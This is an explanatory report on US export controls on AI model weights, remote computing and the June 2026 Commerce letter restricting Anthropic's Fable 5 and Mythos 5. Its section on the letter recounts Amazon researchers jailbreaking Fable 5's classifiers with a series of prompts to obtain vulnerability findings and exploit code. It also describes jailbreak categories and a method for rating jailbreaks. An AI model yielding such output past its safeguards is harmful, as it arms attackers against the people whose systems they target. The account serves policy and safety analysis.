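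The security conditions required operators to keep the weights on devices that no other organization used, vet staff with unescorted access and build server rooms without windows. Operators also had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection to the weights. If the permitted rate would allow someone to extract the weights in six months or less, the connection had to be a narrow interface for a defined purpose, such as running the model. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, so this stricter requirement would apply from about 127 kilobytes per second.

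BIS was more lenient about foreign employees' access to weights. Showing covered weights to a foreign engineer in California could have been a deemed export, but BIS exempted permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or another favored country. An American AI company could therefore hire a Chinese or Indian engineer to work on its most advanced model without a license under 4E091.

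### Weights made outside the United States

BIS also claimed authority over some models that had never been in the United States. Under its foreign direct product rules, an item made abroad can be subject to the EAR because its maker used American technology or equipment. BIS added such a rule for weights above the threshold if a developer had trained them on advanced chips subject to the EAR.

A French company that trained such a model in Paris on Nvidia chips could share the weights with a German company under the license exception, but it would need an American license to give them to a company in India. Fine-tuning the model on chips with no American technology would not exempt it from the rule, because BIS included models trained further or compressed after the original training.

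BIS also told cloud companies to ask customers from outside the favored countries whether they planned to export any covered model trained on rented computing power. It warned that a provider that helped with an unlicensed export might be aiding and abetting a violation.

Most people use advanced AI models through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model and receive its answers. The weights stay on the provider's computers. BIS wrote that its strategy would allow continued worldwide use through apps and APIs, "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions". It regarded this as a way to share the models' benefits without giving up the weights. A company in India that could not get a license for the weights could still pay to use the model.

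### Non-enforcement and the GAO decision

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule, and called the policies behind it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The department planned to replace the rule.

The press release did not repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, because the department still had to publish another rule to remove it from the Code of Federal Regulations. The wording of the release made this easy to miss. The web version said the department had "announced" a rescission, and the PDF said it had "initiated" one. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) also uses "Rescinds" in its headline but "initiated" in its text.

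On 26 February 2026, BIS sent a final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, then withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had earlier described the project as a plan to rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule and introduce a more streamlined framework for using American AI technology abroad.

Meanwhile Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to look at the press release under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has a limited time to overturn the rule using special procedures. The department had not sent the press release to Congress or GAO.

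GAO answered on 12 May 2026, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It agreed with the department that the planned rescission was not yet a final action and so was not open to review. But it concluded that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule, because it applied to everyone the AI Diffusion Rule covered, had future effect, and changed policy.

The Commerce Department had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its enforcement discretion, and compared the press release to earlier cases in which GAO had found that an enforcement policy did not need to go to Congress. GAO distinguished those cases because people's legal duties had stayed the same. In one of them, the Justice Department had adopted a "zero-tolerance" policy of prosecuting people who entered the country illegally, which the law already forbade. GAO added an example of its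 own, in which the Department of Education had suspended the penalties for missing student loan payments for a year, but borrowers still owed the money with interest. The Commerce Department, by contrast, was acting as if the AI Diffusion Rule no longer existed, so exporters in practice had no duty to apply for licenses. GAO also cited the department's own statement that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to argue that the policy concerned only the department's internal operations.

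The decision had little practical effect. GAO could not make the department submit the policy to Congress or enforce the rule. Warren had the decision printed in the *Congressional Record* on 18 May, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), but BIS still did not enforce the rule.

Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, advised companies that the rule remained legally in effect and that they should keep checking their transactions against it. The government has five years to bring a case under ECRA, so a later administration could in principle pursue a company that had relied on the press release. The company would have a good argument that the government had told it the rule would not be enforced, but it would have to make it in an enforcement case.

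ECCN 4E091 was therefore still on the control list when Anthropic received its letter on 12 June 2026, but Commerce had chosen not to enforce it. Some commentary wrongly treats it as already rescinded by then, which suggests that Commerce used a letter when it had no published controls on models left. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, labeled the rule "now defunct" while it was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

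Enforcing 4E091 would have restricted less than the letter, which required a license for every foreign person. Under 4E091, most of Anthropic's foreign employees would have been exempt, and customers abroad could have kept using the models through an API.

### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, when its interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The new rule calls artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", or "SI", as Executive Order 14434 told agencies to do, so an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an advanced AI chip. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

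The rule's main purpose was to close a gap in the chip controls. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a data center in another country. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS kept part of that position but added section 744.24, an end-use control on the chips that the data center needs.

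Under section 744.24, an exporter needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center if it knows the data center will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance.

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a total processing performance of about 15,800, and

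12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760.

The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. If a Japanese data center plans to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI company, its supplier needs a license to ship the chips. If it plans to rent out 700, section 744.24 does not apply.

This is a small cluster by the standards of the leading AI companies. At 40% of their peak speed, which is typical of large training runs, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The limit therefore restricts much smaller projects than the ones 4E091 covered, as well as large services that run finished models. A low limit may also make it harder for a company to build a large cluster from several small rentals. BIS adds up the computing power of data centers that are networked to work as a unit, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote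 Access* (2026).

If a data center starts supplying Chinese customers with more than the limit after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a license for the change of use. Data centers that were already doing so when the rule came out have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable.

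BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case, which is more lenient than the old rule's presumption of denial for most foreign recipients of model weights. It also exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, so a Chinese retailer can continue renting chips abroad to recommend products.

The rest of the new rule mostly covers chip exports and manufacturing. Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, unless the recipient is an American company and the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS also tightened the checks on factories that make advanced chips for designers in certain countries. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

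### What the new rule leaves uncontrolled

BIS kept parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that concern chips, including an exception for chip manufacturing and its claim of worldwide jurisdiction over foreign-made AI chips. It removed 4E091, the control list entry for model weights, without replacing it. Since 19 November 2026, no entry on the list has been specific to model weights, and the amount of computation used to train a model no longer triggers a license requirement. An American company that wants to give the weights of its best closed model to a customer in India only has to check the other export controls, such as those on the customer and the intended use.

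Section 744.24 doesn't fill that gap, because BIS measures the computing power a data center supplies, not what a model can do. A Chinese company can train or run any model on 700 rented H100s. The control also applies only to exports, reexports and transfers abroad, so it does not cover chips that stay in an American data center, even if a Chinese company rents them.

There is also no specific control on foreign users who send questions to an American model. A Chinese company that used a model very heavily through an overseas data center might count as receiving a significant volume of computing power, since BIS included "direct or indirect access". But the license requirement would apply to the chips in the data center and would not depend on how capable the model was.

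However, unpublished weights held in the United States are still subject to the EAR, as were the Ohio sensors that were on no control list. BIS can use the notification clauses in part 744 to require a license for a particular model, and now that 4E091 has been repealed, a letter is the most direct way to do so.

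## The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It switched both off that Friday night, hours after receiving a letter from the Commerce Secretary, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the mistakes in software that let attackers break in. Because Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive cybersecurity, and offered Fable 5 to everyone. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for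 a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Fable 5's defenses against misuse by hackers include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and stop the model from answering when a request or reply might be harmful. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. A programmer who asks Fable 5 to look for security flaws in her own code may get no answer, because an attacker could ask the same thing about someone else's code.

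A "jailbreak" is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Because of the safety margin, jailbreaking Fable 5 does not necessarily produce anything dangerous. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. Minor ones unlock only low-risk answers, narrow harmful ones unlock a specific dangerous behavior, and universal ones unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviors. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations helped Anthropic test the safeguards for thousands of hours. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

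A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic did not legally need approval. In an executive order of 2 June, President Trump had told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models before release.

### From Amazon's warning to the letter

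On Thursday 11 June, two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials about Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks from the model, as Nolan reported in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Amazon may have run the tests on its own initiative, although an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked it for feedback.

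Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued in several calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow. The two sides disagree about what the officials told him. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it imposed the controls reluctantly after he refused. Other officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. But a source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had heard nothing about a national security threat before it got 90 minutes to pull the model. Both accounts could be accurate if the officials asked for a fix without explaining why they thought it was urgent.

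The government and Anthropic were already in a legal fight. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Sacks denied that the export controls were related to the dispute.

### The letter of 12 June

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it and addressed it to Amodei. Bloomberg published the text four days later.

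Lutnick named two items, which Harvard Law Review quotes as "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS had controlled only model weights. If Lutnick meant the models themselves, this is the first time Commerce has treated a model as controlled technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

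He cited section 744.22(b), the notification clause on military intelligence, and used its wording about an "unacceptable risk" of use or diversion. He also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), an ECRA provision concerning interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. Lawyers dispute whether either provision supports the letter.

The license requirement applied to exports, reexports and in-country transfers "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick expressly included deemed exports. If using a model over the internet counts as an export, which is also in dispute, an American in Rome would have needed a license because of her location, and a Canadian in Chicago on a work visa would have needed one because of his nationality.

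Anthropic and most reporters described the rule as covering "foreign nationals", but it applied to foreign persons as the EAR defines them. A French citizen with a green card is a foreign national but not a foreign person, so Anthropic could still have given her access inside the United States. The rule made no exception for Anthropic's own staff, so its engineers on temporary work visas could not use the two models in the company's American offices without a license.

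HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reported that Anthropic had to apply for an individual license through BIS's online system and mention the letter in its application. "Failure to comply will result in prompt criminal and civil penalties", Lutnick wrote, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. The requirement would last "until further notice", meaning until BIS sent another letter to change or cancel it.

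Lutnick did not mention cybersecurity or Jassy's warning. He also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, or why a risk from countries such as China and Russia called for licenses for users in Britain and Canada. He made the finding that section 744.22(b) requires but gave no evidence for it, which is why news reports on the letter seem to conflict. iTnews, carrying the Reuters story, reported that Lutnick had warned of diversion to foreign military intelligence, while News Times, carrying Bloomberg's, reported that he had given no basis for the restrictions.

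The letter also gave Anthropic no performance threshold to design around. Nvidia's letters had included thresholds for its future chips, so its engineers could work out which designs would need a license. Lutnick instead controlled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by name. Six days later, in a letter from the office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives were still asking him what criteria he would use to lift the requirement.

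### Why Anthropic shut the models off for everyone

Lutnick had not restricted access for Americans inside the United States, so Anthropic could in principle have kept serving them. But the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

A chip company can mostly comply with a letter by checking the shipping address. An AI company can estimate a user's location from their internet connection, but not whether someone in Chicago is a citizen, a green-card holder or a student on a visa. To find out, Anthropic would have needed identity or immigration documents from users of Fable 5, which it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It also offered the model through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services, where business customers may build it into products whose users Anthropic cannot identify.

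Mistakes could have been very expensive, because the civil penalties apply even to unintended violations. If BIS counted each foreign user as one violation and fined the company $374,474 for each, a thousand users would cost it

1,000 × $374,474 ≈ $374 million.

Licenses could not have solved the problem quickly either, given the 90-day review period and the presumption of denial.

Nolan's source described a 90-minute deadline, which would have left no time to build a system for checking documents. Anthropic's statements do not mention this deadline, and an "is informed" notice normally applies on receipt, so the 90 minutes may have been an informal allowance from officials. Anthropic disabled both models that night and left its other models running.

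### The dispute over the risk

Officials said Fable 5 was a special case because its underlying model was so capable. One told Axios that no other model on the market had exceeded Mythos's level, so none posed the same risk, and that any future model above that level would have to go through the government before release. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) also quotes an official as saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security defenses, perhaps within a few weeks. On that view, even a good fix from Anthropic might not have been enough.

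A senior official also blamed Anthropic's conduct, telling Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in handling the flaw had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

The government also had concerns about China, although Lutnick did not set them out in the letter. The news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already used Amazon's method, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it, and that the company bans the use of its products in China. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly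 including a South Korean telecommunications company. If that was a major reason for the letter, it would at least explain why Lutnick cited a clause about diversion.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global, he said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of Commerce that tests AI models.

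Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its 12 June statement, it wrote that the government had provided only verbal evidence, and that the technique was essentially asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It also wrote that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic examined Amazon's report and tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all find the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had shown how to exploit only one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model.

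This is strong evidence that the results in Amazon's report were not themselves dangerous, because an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could get them elsewhere. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the outcome. The tests also covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, and a more persistent attacker might have used similar prompts to get further. Anthropic found that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos-level models, and the government has published nothing to contradict this. But Anthropic's first public statement left out the exploit code, which the company disclosed on 30 June.

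Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This also helps the company's case, because it makes it harder to see how CAISI's testing, which Kessler had pointed to, could have justified cutting off every foreign user. Officials may still have had reason to worry, since the original safeguards could have been strong and still had one narrow gap.

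Anthropic objected to the process as well as the finding. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new one, because all their safeguards have similar weaknesses. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

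### The exemption for Mythos 5 on 26 June

Technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and the two sides talked almost daily after that. Allied governments were still cut off. Gizmodo reported that Trump refused British prime minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, this time to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. He wrote that the talks had made "significant progress" and that there were now appropriate safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations in an annex to the letter, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. According to Semafor, the annex listed more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies.

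Most staff at these institutions had probably never needed a license, because they were Americans working in the United States. The exemption mattered because the institutions no longer had to separate foreign employees from the rest. Anthropic only had to check whether an organization was on the list, which was easy.

Mythos 5, the most dangerous version of the model, therefore came back first. This makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the model, since Mythos 5 had a short list of known users and Fable 5 was for the general public. It was probably an oversight that Anthropic's foreign engineers could now work with Mythos 5 but still needed a license for Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards.

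Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The first letter's other requirements stayed in force. Because he narrowed the requirement instead of granting a license, he avoided the interagency review that license applications go through.

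On the same day OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, released its new model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

### The withdrawal on 30 June

On the evening of 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a public post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he attributed the decision to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. Anthropic no longer needed a license to export, reexport or transfer either model, or to release it to foreign persons in the United States.

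In the letter, again addressed to Brown, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks in the models without waiting to be asked, help the government develop rules for releasing these and later models, and report malicious activity to the government. He reserved the right to reimpose a license requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

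Commerce did not issue a license, so these commitments are not license conditions. Breaking one would probably not violate the EAR, but the Secretary could respond with another letter. The second commitment also goes well beyond the problem that started the dispute. Lutnick had controlled two models, and lifted the controls partly in return for cooperation on models that Anthropic had not yet released.

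### What Anthropic changed and what it promised

The main technical change was a new classifier to detect the behavior described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in more than 99% of attempts, and that the rest may produce information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. That figure applies to one technique and is little evidence of how well Fable 5 would resist a different one.

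The new classifier, added to fix a flaw that Anthropic considered minor, also blocks more harmless requests, especially in routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

None of this changed who could use Fable 5. Lutnick had justified the controls by citing the risk that the model would be diverted to foreign military intelligence, but Anthropic reopened it to users around the world with a filter on what it would answer. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear how the company had addressed the department's concerns about access by foreign nationals. The simplest explanation is that officials had been worried about the jailbreak all along and used the clause on military intelligence because it was the quickest legal tool.

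In its post of 30 June, Anthropic set out its undertakings to the government in more detail than Lutnick had:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to both the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to help with testing.
- It will quickly investigate and report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
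- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers toward a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic describes the list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. It had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years.

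It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a method for rating jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone else could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first, since weaker models could do the same things. Officials and Anthropic had no such agreed scale in June, when officials saw the technique as a threat to national security and Anthropic saw it as a minor flaw.

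Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July through its apps and developer platform, with the cloud services to follow. It restored Mythos 5 only for the American organizations approved on 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a license to offer Mythos 5 to anyone else, but it wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners in the United States and abroad.

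Anthropic called the outcome constructive and asked for binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers. But in the filing for its stock market listing in October, it warned investors that its position on AI safety could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*.

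## Whether the cited laws authorized the Anthropic letter

Lutnick cited two legal grounds for controlling Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The statute, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), doesn't list target countries, so it could support a worldwide license requirement. But it covers only technology that the government has already identified through a set process. The regulation, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, doesn't require that process, but it applies only when the risk involves the military intelligence services of a short list of countries.

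No court ruled on the merits of either ground. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing (HSF Kramer, *License to model*, 2026), and Commerce withdrew the requirement after 18 days.

### How a technology becomes "emerging"

Congress wrote section 4817 of the U.S. Code for technologies that matter to national security but aren't covered by the existing control lists. Subsection (a) requires the President to lead a "regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify them, in coordination with the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. A technology qualifies only if it is essential to national security and is not already one of several kinds of "critical technologies" listed in foreign investment law.

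The agencies must draw on public information, classified intelligence, reviews of foreign investments and the advice of Commerce's technical committees. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls might affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread abroad. The process must also include a notice and comment period. Under a separate policy statement in the U.S. Code, the agencies should also use the expertise of industry and academia.

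Subsection (b)(1), the one Lutnick cited, then directs the Commerce Secretary to control "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". The Secretary can do this by publishing regulations or by imposing interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress therefore expressly approved "is informed" letters for emerging technologies. Another provision of ECRA, section 4813(a)(15), directs Commerce to maintain a process for telling people individually that they need a license.

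The harder question is whether anyone had identified the models. Fable 5 had been public for three days, too short for a comment period on that model. Commerce could argue that it had identified a broader class of technology earlier. In November 2018, BIS asked for public comments on 14 categories of possible emerging technologies, one of which was artificial intelligence and machine learning. But BIS was asking how to identify such technologies, and the AI category was broad enough to include much of the software industry. When BIS settled on four technologies under section 4817 in August 2022, it named them in a published rule: two semiconductor materials, a type of chip-design software and an engine technology.

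The AI Diffusion Rule might have been a better legal basis for the letter, since BIS had invited comments on the rule's control of model weights. But Commerce could hardly rely on the rule after refusing to enforce it.

The government's best argument relies on the word "interim". A full interagency process with public comments takes months, and a dangerous technology can spread in days, so an interim control would do little good if the Secretary had to wait for that process to finish. But an interim control would still be useful after identification, because it could apply while BIS drafted a permanent rule. Requiring identification first also fits the words "technology identified" better. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) read the law similarly when it was new, telling clients that it effectively required an "interagency, regular order process".

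In July, Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the lack of interagency review but did not resolve this. According to S&P Global, he said that for these letters BIS doesn't "necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for a license. That fairly describes a letter under part 744 of the EAR, but section 4817 requires the agencies to work together earlier, when they identify the technology.

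### The subsection numbers in the House letter

The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked whether he had followed this interagency and public notice process, but their letter, from the Office of Representative Liccardo, wrongly cites section 4817(b)(2)(B) as its source. That subparagraph only covers what the Secretary is to consider when setting the level of control, namely the lists of restricted countries and the technology's potential end uses and end users. The interagency process is in (a)(1) and the comment period is in (a)(2)(C).

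In another question the members cited (b)(2) as a whole. Part of it mentions coordination with the Defense and State Departments, but none of it requires public notice. They also once cited section 744.22 as part of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, though they gave the correct title, 15, elsewhere. These mistakes don't weaken the members' point, since the statute does require the process they described.

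### Other limits in section 4817

Even for a technology the agencies have identified, the Secretary may not use subsection (b) to control anything described in section 1702(b) of title 50. The Berman Amendment, which is part of section 1702(b), protects the free exchange of "informational materials" such as books and films. The Harvard Law Review describes the amendment as a limit on economic sanctions but not on the EAR. That description overlooks section 4817(b)(4), which applies the same limit to the subsection Lutnick cited.

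An Anthropic customer argued in a lawsuit that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. This is harder to argue for a model than for a book, because the Treasury Department's version of the exemption covers material that already exists, and a model generates its answers on request. But the argument is stronger against this ground than against section 744.22(b), which has no exemption for informational materials.

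Congress also excused the Secretary from requiring licenses when an American company sells a finished product that it generally makes available to its customers. Fable 5 fits that description fairly well. The Secretary may still choose to control such a sale, so the exception doesn't make the letter unlawful, but it suggests that Congress was more worried about the transfer of know-how than about ordinary sales.

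The letter's worldwide scope is a smaller problem under section 4817. The Secretary must usually require licenses for at least the countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo, and nothing in the section prevents the Secretary from requiring them for other countries. If the agencies had identified models like Fable 5 as an emerging technology, a license requirement for Britain and Canada would have been easier to defend.

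### Military intelligence and every foreign person

Under section 744.22(b), Lutnick had to find an unacceptable risk that the models would reach a military-intelligence end use or end user tied to one of the listed countries, such as China or Russia.

The definition of end use is limited to work on munitions and certain other military items, so it fits hacking poorly. The Commerce Control List has entries for tools that deliver intrusion software, such as 4D004, but they are not among the military entries the definition covers. A Russian officer's use of Fable 5 to write such a tool would meet the definition only if the tool was also on the Munitions List.

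The definition of end user is much easier to meet, because it depends on the GRU being military, not on what the GRU does with the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers exporters to section 744.21 for other government intelligence organizations. Those would include China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian agency that the US government has blamed for major hacking campaigns. If officials were mainly worried about that ministry, Lutnick cited the wrong clause.

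Lutnick's finding of a risk was probably defensible. The GRU has a long record of cyberattacks, and Mythos 5's hacking abilities would be useful to it. Mayer Brown concludes that the public record gave BIS a factual basis for its concern about foreign military intelligence. The firm objects to what BIS did with that finding, calling a license requirement for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, "without precedent".

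Harvard Law Review also finds it odd that Lutnick cited a clause about specific countries in a letter that covered the whole world. In section 744.22, BIS names military-intelligence organizations from ten countries, none of them an American ally. For organizations located outside the listed countries, the list of names is complete. A British officer using Fable 5 in London is therefore not an end user the clause describes.

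### The case for a worldwide requirement

The clause can apply to exports to countries that are not listed. It covers "diversion", and goods can reach the GRU through a distributor in Canada, as in the Ohio sensors example. It also covers the listed countries' military-intelligence organizations wherever they are, including a GRU officer in Vienna. The chip letters also provide some support, because the July 2023 notice to Nvidia applied to parts of the Middle East, although not to every country.

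Diversion is also harder to detect when customers use a model remotely. In Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, Khawam and Schnabel explain that users can falsify their location and hide their identity, and that a prompt leaves outsiders much less evidence to find than a shipment or a meeting. A chip exporter can investigate a suspicious distributor before sending anything, but an AI company may have millions of users and answer each of them within seconds.

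A spy may not need the weights, either, if a model will give out controlled information in its answers. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers, using plain questions and no jailbreaks. All of them produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category of the Munitions List. The institute did not build anything to check the information's accuracy, so the tests are better evidence that models will answer such questions than that the answers would help an army.

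Together these points make a reasonable case for requiring a license to offer Fable 5, in any country, to users whose identity Anthropic had not checked. They don't justify the letter Lutnick sent. Mythos 5 was available only to a few known partners, so anonymous users were not the problem there. Anthropic also knew the identities and nationalities of its own foreign engineers.

Even for Fable 5, the letter required a license for a British customer who had proved her identity. It didn't require one for an American inside the United States, although a foreign agent could borrow or steal an American's account as easily as hers.

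Almost anything sold online could reach the GRU through a third country. If that possibility is enough, BIS could use any notice under section 744.22(b) to require licenses worldwide, and the list of countries would have little effect. Courts usually avoid readings that make part of a text pointless. The government could reply that the risk must be "unacceptable" and that few products are dangerous enough to qualify. But the section sets no standard for what is unacceptable, so the only limit would be the Secretary's judgment.

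BIS had tried to change these controls through ordinary rulemaking before. In July 2024, its *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* proposed revising the rules on military-intelligence end uses and end users.

### Technology, software or neither

Section 744.22(b) applies to "any item subject to the EAR", and an item can be a commodity, software or technology. Section 4817 mentions only technology. The letter can be valid on either ground only if the models fit into one of these categories.

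The weights are the easiest part of a model to classify as technology. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and nobody can run Fable 5 without its weights. BIS took this view in 2025 when it classified model weights under 4E091, where the E stands for technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) calls the weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls, but points out that they never leave Anthropic's servers when customers use the model. A control on weights would therefore mostly affect the company's foreign employees, including some of the researchers it might need to fix the safeguards.

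The code that runs the model is software, which the EAR define as programs, meaning instructions for a computer. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. If Fable 5 counted as object code, giving a copy to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco would not be a deemed export. It might still fall under section 4817, because in 2022 BIS read "technology" in that section broadly enough to include chip-design software and semiconductor materials.

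Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick never identified which items the models are necessary to develop, produce or use. The general definition of technology in the EAR also uses the word "necessary", although the firm says the regulations use "required" instead. "Required" is a narrower test that BIS applies in many entries on the control list. It matters less for a letter under section 744.22(b), which can cover technology that is not on the list. The definition does give "models" as an example of a form technology can take, but Mayer Brown traces that wording back to at least 1996, before anyone could have meant AI models.

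Under another theory, if Fable 5 tells a user how to build a controlled piece of equipment, the answer itself may be technology. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. Khawam and Schnabel think existing law clearly covers such answers, because the definition of technology depends on what the information is for, not on who or what wrote it.

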